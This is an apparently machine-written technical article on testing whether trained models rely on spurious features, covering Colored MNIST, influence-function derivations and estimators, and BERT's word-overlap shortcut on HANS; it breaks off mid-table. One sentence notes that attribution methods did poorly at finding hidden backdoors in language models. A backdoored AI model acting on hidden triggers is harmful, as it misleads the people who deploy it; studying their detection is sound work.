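# Detecting a trained model's reliance on spurious features with influence, perturbation and cross-environment tests

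## What it means for a model to rely on a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer in a model's training data but is irrelevant to the task, so the correlation may not hold in other data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, describes a thought experiment in which a program has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. The program can score well by separating green pictures from beige ones, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach. The colour of the landscape is the spurious feature, while the shape of the animal is a core feature, meaning one that is relevant to the task.

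*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) retells the real case of a network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it carried information about how common pneumonia was at each hospital but none about the patient's lungs.

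### Training and environments

A model of this kind is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. Training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ (the correct answer), and from a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the examples pooled together:

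$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Training a model to minimise its average loss on the training data is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average loss does not depend on why a feature predicts the label, so if cows usually appear on grass in the training images, a model can lower its loss by using the grass just as it can by using the horns.

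Pooling data also hides signs that a feature is spurious. Data usually come from several environments (some papers say "domains"). An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital or one time period, with its own distribution. In one country 80% of cow pictures might show pasture and in another 90%, while cows have the same shape in both. The shift from 80% to 90% is a sign that the background is spurious. But engineers commonly shuffle all their data before dividing them into training and test sets, which hides the shift. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this happened to MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, and so discarded the information about what stays stable across writers.

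### Colored MNIST

The same digits supply a small problem in which every quantity is known. Arjovsky and colleagues call it Colored MNIST, and its recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict. A perfect reader of digits is now right only 75% of the time.
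3. Colour the image green for label 0 and red for label 1, but let the colour disagree with the final label at a rate $p^e$ that depends on the environment $e$.

| Environment | Rate of disagreement $p^e$ | Accuracy from colour alone | Accuracy from digit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 0.2 | 80% | 75% |
| Training, second | 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 0.9 | 10% | 75% |

If the two training environments are the same size, colour is right on 85% of the pooled images. Colour is right and the digit wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of all images, while the digit is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. When the two point to different labels, colour is therefore right nearly twice as often as the digit. A model gets the highest accuracy on the pooled data by always following colour, and using the digit as well would not improve it.

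An ERM-trained network came close to following this policy. It reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, where random guessing would give 50%. The training accuracy is slightly higher than colour alone allows, presumably because the network memorised some training images. A network given the same images in grey reached 73.0% in the test environment, so the digits were learnable.

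### Why held-out accuracy does not show the problem

The standard check on a trained model is to measure its accuracy on a random held-out part of the data. In Colored MNIST, held-out images from the training environments have the same colours in the same proportions, so a model that uses only colour scores about 85% on them, while a model that uses only the digit's shape scores at most 75%. The check therefore ranks the model that relies on the spurious feature above the one that doesn't.

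Testing on a held-out environment does not help reveal reliance on a spurious feature if that environment resembles the training environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) took three Colored MNIST environments and held out each in turn. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that penalises features whose link to the label shifts between environments, on every held-out environment. Yet the IRM model was consistently more accurate in the worst case over all possible environments. They compare this to having pictures of cows in grasslands, woods and forests. All three settings are green, so a model that relies on colour passes on any of them, and there are no desert pictures to expose that reliance.

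In these examples the spurious feature raises accuracy on data from the same sources. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible model on such photographs has to use the ink. But the ink will be absent when the model is used to help make the diagnosis.

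But they argue that this conflict is only part of the problem. Often many different models reach the same held-out accuracy but use different features, which they call underspecification. They trained sets of models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines things like the starting parameters. The models matched on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. A tester therefore has to examine each trained model, because a clean result for one does not carry over to another trained with the same recipe and data.

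A good score on unfamiliar data does not prove that a model avoids relying on spurious features. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can do well on such data by accident and still fail when conditions change again.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

"The model has a spurious correlation" can mean three things. It can mean that a feature correlates with the label, which is a claim about the data. It can mean that the model relies on the feature, so that its output depends on the feature to some degree, which is a claim about one trained model. Or it can mean that this reliance does harm, which is a claim about both the model and the setting where people use it. A spurious feature that a model relies on is called a shortcut.

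A model does not necessarily rely on every feature that correlates with a label in its training data. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for training models to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another. In MNLI, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. But Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that, of two language models trained on these data, BERT exploited contradiction-linked features that RoBERTa did not.

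Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) give a cleaner demonstration in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They stacked two small pictures into one image. The bottom half, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. The top half was a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly throughout training. It was a handwritten 0 or 1 in one version and a photograph of an aeroplane or a car in the other. They trained the same kind of network on each version, then blanked out the top half to test it on the clothes alone. With digits on top, held-out accuracy was 99.95%, but accuracy on the clothes alone was 50.75%, roughly chance. With aeroplanes and cars on top, the figures were 99.12% and 98.95%. The correlation was perfect in both versions and the held-out scores were almost identical, yet one network relied on the top half almost completely and the other hardly at all. Their explanation is that networks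 rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the core one, and telling 0 from 1 is easier than telling a coat from a dress.

Which features are easy to learn depends on the model as well as the data. Murali and colleagues show this by training two models on the same dataset to sort digits into even and odd. In the training images, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test images, the patch is placed at random. One model is a Deep Sets network, which cuts the image into pieces, processes each separately, and combines the results without regard to where the pieces came from. Its output cannot depend on which corner the patch is in, so the patch does it no harm. The other is a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with separate weights for every pixel position. It learns to associate the corner with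 the label and does badly on the test images. Reliance is therefore a property of the model, and inspecting the dataset alone could not distinguish these two cases.

Murali and colleagues call the patch "benign" for the first network and "harmful" for the second, which treats reliance and harm as the same thing. This causes no problem in their examples, because the test images always break the link. In practice, a model can rely on a spurious feature without causing harm. A model that relies on the hospital's token may predict well for years in the same three hospitals, then fail when a fourth one buys it.

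Relying on a spurious feature can also harm some patients and spare others. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94 when the ill patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. A detector would be most useful for the patients without drains, because nobody has treated them yet. The gap alone does not prove that the network relied on the drains, because treated patients may have had larger, more visible collapses, but heatmaps of the network's early layers did highlight the drains.

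### Who decides that a feature is spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it arose by chance or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers by the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, counting a paper more than once if it gave several. The most common reason, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), is socially or ethically harmful (28%), or departs from how humans do the task (18%). Only 4% of papers cited a lack of causation. Using other criteria makes some sense, because a non-causal correlation can be dependable. For example, the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be because both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could use one to predict the other.

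Most often, someone who knows the subject judges whether a feature is spurious. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag is spurious for estimating the patient's age because it has no clinical bearing on age, and they say that knowing this takes domain expertise. Sometimes common knowledge is enough. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that merely tends to appear with it. They showed crowd workers 1,160 pairings of an object class with a visual feature, and the workers labelled 160 of the features spurious by majority vote.

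The alternative is to define spurious features by comparing environments, which requires a causal assumption. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that environments may differ in almost any way, so long as the average label, given its direct causes, stays the same. A predictor that remains valid across every such environment then uses only those direct causes, and whatever else correlates with the label is spurious. But a tester has only a few environments, and has to assume that a feature whose link to the label is steady in those will be steady in the rest. If the colours in Colored MNIST had disagreed with the label at a rate of 0.1 in both training environments, comparing the two would not have identified colour as spurious.

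Backgrounds in photographs are hard to classify as spurious features because they carry real information about what is in the picture. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained models on pictures from which they had removed the object. The models chose correctly among nine classes 40–50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. For about 35% of the test images, a model trained in the ordinary way was right only with the background's help. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on 1,000 classes and found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by 12–16 percentage points. Given only the background, six representative models chose the correct class 13.3% of the time on average, against 0.1% for guessing, and their wrong answers tended to be related to the missing object.

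The background predicts the label in the training data, but that link can break. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto scenes that fit them less and less well, accuracy fell by 9–19 points between the best matches and the worst. Whether the background is spurious also depends on whether it is relevant to the task, a question no experiment settles. It is irrelevant for a car that must recognise a cow on a motorway. For software that sorts holiday photographs much like the ones it was trained on, the background is fair evidence, and people use it too. Sometimes a feature's relevance depends on an accident of the label set. Bell and Wang show a photograph from the class "tench", a kind of fish, in which the angler holding up the catch counts as irrelevant only because the dataset has no label for anglers.

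A model can rely heavily on image backgrounds without being fragile. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to exploit backgrounds more and also to hold up better when the background changed. A test gives the same measurements whatever the intended task, so it can establish how far a model relies on a feature the tester names, but the tester has to justify calling that feature spurious.

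Influence tests look for the training examples that pushed the model towards a given prediction and check whether those examples share the suspect feature. Perturbation tests measure how much the output changes when the tester adds, removes or replaces the feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Cross-environment tests check whether the model's behaviour, including its response to the feature, stays the same across environments.

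## How the influence of a single training example is measured

An influence test measures how much one training example contributed to a prediction. The standard definition compares two models, one trained on all $n$ examples and the other on the same data without example $j$. The difference between their losses on a test input is the leave-one-out influence of $j$ on that input. If the model trained without $j$ has a higher loss on a picture of a cow, then including $j$ improved the prediction for that picture, and if it has a lower loss, including $j$ made it worse.

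Measuring the influence of each of $n$ training examples directly means training $n$ extra models, each with one example left out, which is impractical for a large network. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted the influence function, an approximation that statisticians had developed decades earlier for much smaller models. This approximation needs only the trained model and some calculus.

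### From removal to a small change in weight

Write $\ell_j(\theta)$ for the loss on example $j$ and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training data. Now give example $j$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)\big]$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. The method finds how fast the optimum moves as $\epsilon$ changes from zero, then extrapolates linearly to $-1/n$.

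The gradient $\nabla$ of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

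Here $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Multiplying the example's gradient by $H^{-1}$ in effect divides it by this curvature. A single example can therefore move the parameters a long way in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because moving them there would quickly raise the average loss.

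Extrapolating to $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the predicted shift in the parameters, and the chain rule turns that into a predicted change in the loss on a test input:

$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta), \qquad \ell_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta_{-j}) - \ell_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

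A positive value means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example is helpful. Papers differ on the sign convention. Koh and Liang measure the effect of adding weight to the example instead of removing it, so their score has the opposite sign.

The Hessian in the formula can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang left it out for a logistic regression that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image of a 7 then counted as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 counted as harmful. Many of the 7s turned out to be harmful when the Hessian was included.

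The derivation assumes that the average loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of neural networks. Their loss is nearly flat in most directions, which makes the inverse of $H$ very large, and it curves downwards in some. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the trained parameters. Many methods also replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation of the Hessian that has no negative curvature for common loss functions. The amount of damping can matter a lot. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a direction with curvature of about −5 in a ResNet, a standard type of image network. The regularisation used in training was about 0.0001, far too small to offset it.

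### A worked example

Fitting the model $y = \theta x$ by least squares to the four points (1,1), (1,1), (1,1) and (2,0) gives $\theta = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 3/7$, or about 0.429. Without the last point, $\theta$ would be 1.

Let the loss be half the squared error. At the last point the gradient is $(2\theta - 0)\times 2 = 12/7$, and the Hessian of the average loss is $7/4$. The formula predicts that removing the point will change $\theta$ by

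$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{4}{7}\times\frac{12}{7} = \frac{12}{49} \approx 0.245$$

But refitting to the three remaining points gives $\theta = 1$, a rise of 0.571. The formula gives the correct direction but less than half the actual change.

The gap comes from leverage, which in this model is a point's share of $\sum x^2$ and therefore of the curvature. The last point has a leverage of $4/7$, so removing it takes away its gradient and more than half of the curvature. The formula accounts for the lost gradient but still uses the old Hessian. Dividing the prediction by the remaining share of the curvature, $3/7$, gives exactly 0.571.

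| Points removed | Leverage | Predicted change in $\theta$ | Change on refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (1,1) | 1/7 | −0.082 | −0.095 |
| (2,0) | 4/7 | +0.245 | +0.571 |
| All three (1,1) | 3/7 | −0.245 | −0.429 |

The chain rule can hide an error in the estimated shift in $\theta$. For a test point at (1,1), removing (2,0) lowers the loss from 0.163 to zero. The formula predicts a fall of 0.140, which is much closer than its estimate of $\theta$ would suggest. It treats the test loss as a straight line, which overstates the fall and partly cancels the understated shift in $\theta$.

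Both errors in the table matter for spurious features. An ordinary example in a large dataset has almost no leverage, but one with a rare combination of features can have a lot, because few other examples constrain the parameters involved. So the formula will understate the effect of an example such as one of the few cows on sand. The examples that support a spurious correlation, by contrast, usually number in the thousands and agree with each other. Removing one (1,1) moves $\theta$ by only 0.095, but removing all three moves it by 0.429, more than three times as much. A group of examples can therefore be decisive even when no single member is. Most methods nevertheless score a group by adding its members' scores, an assumption that Quirke and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in the paper on *Bergson*, a software library for tracing predictions to training data.

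### Estimators for large models

For a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. This is infeasible with billions of parameters, so every practical method uses some approximation.

Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian at all. A computer can multiply a Hessian by a vector about as cheaply as it can compute a gradient, and they use this to approximate $v = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}$ once for each test input. A simple product of $v$ with each training gradient then gives all the scores. One way to find $v$ is a stochastic method called LiSSA. It starts from $r_0 = \nabla\ell_{\text{test}}$ and repeats

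$$r_{k} = \nabla\ell_{\text{test}} + (I - \tilde H_k)\,r_{k-1}$$

where $\tilde H_k$ is the Hessian on a few randomly drawn examples, scaled so that the series converges. This gives up exactness. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in their review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, it often takes thousands of steps, and the random draws add error. They prefer EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The inverse is then cheap, but the method ignores interactions between layers.

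TracIn drops the Hessian. It takes several checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters $\theta_t$ from different points in training) and adds up how well the two gradients line up at each, weighted by the learning rate $\eta_t$:

$$\text{TracIn}(j,\text{test}) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t)$$

Schioppa and colleagues point out that TracIn's sum over training steps would be the same if the steps came in any other order. But changing one step alters every later one, and they derive the term for this effect that TracIn leaves out. Many users compute TracIn only at the last checkpoint, which also discards the training history. Unrolling methods account for the effects on later steps. MAGIC does this by differentiating through the whole training run, which takes a lot of computation, while SOURCE approximates the run as a few segments, each with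 constant curvature.

DataInf keeps the curvature but averages the inverses for individual training examples, which have a simple closed form, instead of inverting the average as the formula does. The result is an approximation, and its error shrinks when there are fewer parameters. According to *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025), that makes the method suitable for LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a language model by training small added matrices. The paper also cites an evaluation on language models in which DataInf, LiSSA and Hessian-free scores all did poorly at finding harmful training data and hidden backdoors.

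Projection methods such as TRAK and LoGRA compress each gradient with a random matrix, store the result, and do the curvature correction in the smaller space. The compression loses detail in the gradients, and storing longer vectors to keep more of it soon becomes slow. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that LoGRA took 211 seconds to answer 1,000 queries over 233,000 training examples, and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. Their method factorises the stored gradients and simplifies the curvature, which cut the time to 7 seconds.

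Another approach, called datamodels, is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its subset. This takes a lot of compute, but the predictions are based on real retraining. The linear datamodeling score uses the same idea to evaluate other methods. It is the rank correlation, across subsets, between the sum of the scores a method assigns to a subset's examples and the actual output of a model trained on that subset.

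In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a text encoder, AirRep, to do well on this kind of test. They fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, and the encoder learned to rank the subsets by their effect. On four datasets it had not seen, AirRep's average score was 26.2, where 100 would be a perfect ranking. LoGRA scored 18.5 while using 48 times as much storage, and TracIn scored 11.3. AirRep needs no gradients once trained, but training it requires the 10,000 fine-tuning runs, and its scores have no mathematical derivation. On one dataset, of safe and unsafe answers, an ordinary text-similarity encoder did as well as LoGRA.

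### Whether the scores predict retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the effects of actually removing training examples. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training examples. This second test was fairly lenient, because they retrained the network from its existing weights instead of from scratch, and examples with large predicted effects are the most likely to be distinguishable from noise.

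Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence function estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. The estimates were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their quality also depended on the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the choice of test input.

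Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept these results but dispute what they mean. They split the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a change starting from the trained ones.
2. Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
3. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer.
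4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. The estimate of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ is inexact.

The first three parts made up most of the gap in the neural networks tested. Bae and colleagues attribute those three to a difference in what is being measured, not to error. They define the quantity that the formula does estimate as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it involves starting from the trained model and adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes in the model's predictions on the training data and movement of the parameters. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and each kind of outcome, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

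| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 randomly chosen examples for each network, and with so few points, two unrelated quantities can easily show a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. The individual figures in the first two columns therefore mean little, but their contrast with the last column is too large and too consistent to be chance.

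Schioppa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following the training process. They proved that when two training runs differ by one small change in the loss, the gap between them can grow exponentially as training continues, and they observed this growth in practice. Once the runs are far apart, a straight-line extrapolation from the starting point no longer holds. To test how this affects influence scores, they took a saved model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training with everything else identical. They did this for 32 training examples and 16 test inputs. In BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. In a ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

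The scores were still useful over a small number of training steps. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and trained the model on them for up to 50 steps. In BERT, this corrected the prediction much more often than relabelling random examples of the same class, but in the ResNet the advantage was only about 2%.

This limits what a high score can establish in a test of reliance. Suppose pictures of cows on grass score highly for a prediction of "cow". The tester can infer that the trained model's prediction would change if training continued briefly with more or less weight on those pictures, but not that a model trained without them would have ignored grass. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adopt this narrower reading for language models. They treat a sentence's score as the response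 of the model's grammatical preferences to extra weight on that sentence, not as a forecast of what retraining without it would do.

### Evidence from language models

Li and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of one example, so they repeated the test with 50 random seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and 50 more with a single passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. They then averaged the effects over the seeds and compared them with the influence scores on 487 test passages. The mean rank correlation was 0.36 for LoGRA and 0.40 for LoRIF. They chose the 50 omitted passages at random, so the result is not limited to the most influential ones. Influence scores therefore give some information about the effects of retraining,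 but they rank individual examples only roughly.

The same scores did better at sorting large groups. Li and colleagues removed the quarter of the 232,585 training passages that LoRIF ranked as most helpful to a test passage. The model's perplexity on that passage, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 13.1. When they removed the lowest-ranked quarter instead, perplexity fell by 4.2. Both models had the same amount of training, so the difference comes from which passages were missing. The effect is large, though they used only ten test passages.

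Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods work when many examples carry the same information. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so that only known documents could have supplied each answer. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's accuracy to almost zero, while a plain keyword search did well throughout.

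When 50 documents are equivalent, removing one would change little, so each may rightly get a low score, but it should still outrank documents about other facts. Yu and colleagues give two reasons why the standard calculation fails to rank them this way. First, it averages over every word in a document, although only a few words state the fact. Second, under the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct word, the gradient contains a factor of $1-p$. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact. They replaced the loss with $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, which removes the factor, and counted only the highest-scoring words. Together these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

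The factor of $1-p$ could also mislead a search for shortcuts. A model that relies on grass to recognize cows will be confident about most of its training pictures of cows on grass. The reliance came from those pictures, but their gradients are small, so they get low scores. A misclassified picture of a cow on sand gets a high score.

A high influence score doesn't show which property of the example mattered. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring sentences have the relevant property. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them again without any sentence that their filters matched to a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the missing sentences must have made the difference. To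 isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one, then checked how many of the top ten had the property.

The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars". The result was 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a keyword search found them perfectly, and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for each model, so small differences between methods may not replicate.

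Many of the other high-scoring sentences were more loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might support "the boy hurt himself". In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length to stop a few large ones from dominating, but this gave extra weight to very short texts. As a result, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

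## What influential training examples reveal about a feature

An influence ranking lists training examples, but a tester wants a verdict on a feature. The usual way to get one is to take the examples with the highest influence on a prediction and count how many carry the suspect feature. Written out, the argument is:

1. If the model relied on grass when it classified this picture as a cow, the most influential training examples should show grass.
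2. The most influential training examples do show grass.
3. So the model relied on grass.

Grass in a model's most influential training pictures of cows does not establish that the model relies on grass, because a model that ignores grass could give the same ranking. Suppose that 90% of the training pictures of cows show grass, and that the ten most influential pictures for a model that uses only the animal's shape are in effect chosen at random. All ten will show grass about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Even if all ten always showed grass for a model that relies on it, this result would multiply the odds of reliance by less than three. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because influential examples tend to resemble the test input, and pictures that resemble a cow on grass will share its shape, lighting and pasture all at once.

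### Word overlap in BERT

The argument comes from *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020), which studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Models trained on MNLI tend to answer "entailment" (the hypothesis follows) when the two sentences share most of their words. That answer is wrong for pairs such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed to the output, cannot easily show word overlap because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

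The study fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, with every label other than entailment merged into "non-entailment", and the model reached 84.6% accuracy. The study also took 30 test pairs, including one from each subcategory, from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it.

They first checked that the influence scores were meaningful. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model, and recorded the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They did the same for a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives averages over five random seeds, in percent.

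| Tenth of the training data removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Strongest opposition | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The scores clearly identified examples that supported the prediction, but they identified opposing examples less well. In the inference task, removing the opposing examples raised confidence by only one point more than removing examples with scores near zero, a difference within the variation between seeds.

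The most influential training examples for one HANS input were unrelated to its subject. The input's premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", and its hypothesis put the same statement in the active voice. One of the strongest supporting examples paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In both the supporting and opposing examples, the premise and hypothesis shared words. This makes sense if the model uses word overlap, because a high-overlap pair labelled "entailment" strengthens the association between overlap and entailment, while one labelled "non-entailment" weakens it.

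To measure this pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve for each test input, relating the word overlap $o_j$ of every training pair to its influence score $s_j$ in standard deviations:

$$o_j \approx a\,s_j^2 + b\,s_j + c$$

A positive $a$ means overlap is higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle. For an irrelevant feature, $a$ should be about zero. The reported values are around 0.003, which adds 0.03 to the overlap of a pair three standard deviations out and 0.3 to that of a pair ten standard deviations out. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on a few extreme examples.

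On HANS inputs, the coefficient $a$ averaged 3.28 (in units of 0.001) when the model predicted entailment and 3.30 when it predicted non-entailment. They conclude that the model detects the overlap in both cases. If so, $a$ does not show what decided the answer, because overlap should push the model towards entailment, yet $a$ was just as high when it predicted non-entailment.

On 50 ordinary MNLI inputs, $a$ averaged 0.65. The paper infers that the model relies less on overlap in natural text. But HANS inputs have complete overlap and most ordinary inputs do not, so a ranking that merely favoured training examples similar to the input would show the same drop.

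In their most informative comparison, the researchers took the HANS pairs labelled "entailment" and negated the hypothesis, changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, while the coefficient for negation in the training examples rose from −1.13 to 0.27. The edited pairs still shared most of their words, so a change in the input's own overlap can hardly explain the almost sixfold drop. The researchers interpret the result as two shortcuts competing, with overlap favouring entailment and negation favouring non-entailment. That is plausible, but a ranking that favours training examples similar to the input would also shift towards sentences containing "not". Counting how many predictions changed after the edit would have been a more direct test.

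Influence rankings for this task also depend heavily on single words in the test input. Deleting a word of middling saliency left 79% of the ten most influential examples in the top ten. That share fell to 46% when the deleted word was the one that most favoured the prediction, and to 33% when it was the one that most opposed it. A conclusion based on one or two test inputs is therefore unreliable.

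### Rankings that miss a shortcut

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's presence in the most influential examples is not enough to conclude that the model exploited it, but they consider it a necessary condition. This would mean that a model did not exploit a feature that is absent from those examples, though later results cast doubt on that.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) repeated the overlap experiment with several kinds of score. They also fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, then looked at HANS inputs that it wrongly classified as entailment, where overlap is the most likely cause of the error. The middle column of the table shows the average overlap in the ten highest-scoring training pairs. The last column comes from a separate removal check on 50 ordinary test inputs. It shows how the probability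 of the original prediction changed after retraining without the 500 highest-scoring pairs.

| Score | Overlap in top ten | Change after removing 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Influence function | 0.44 | −0.41 |
| Product of gradients | 0.44 | −0.45 |
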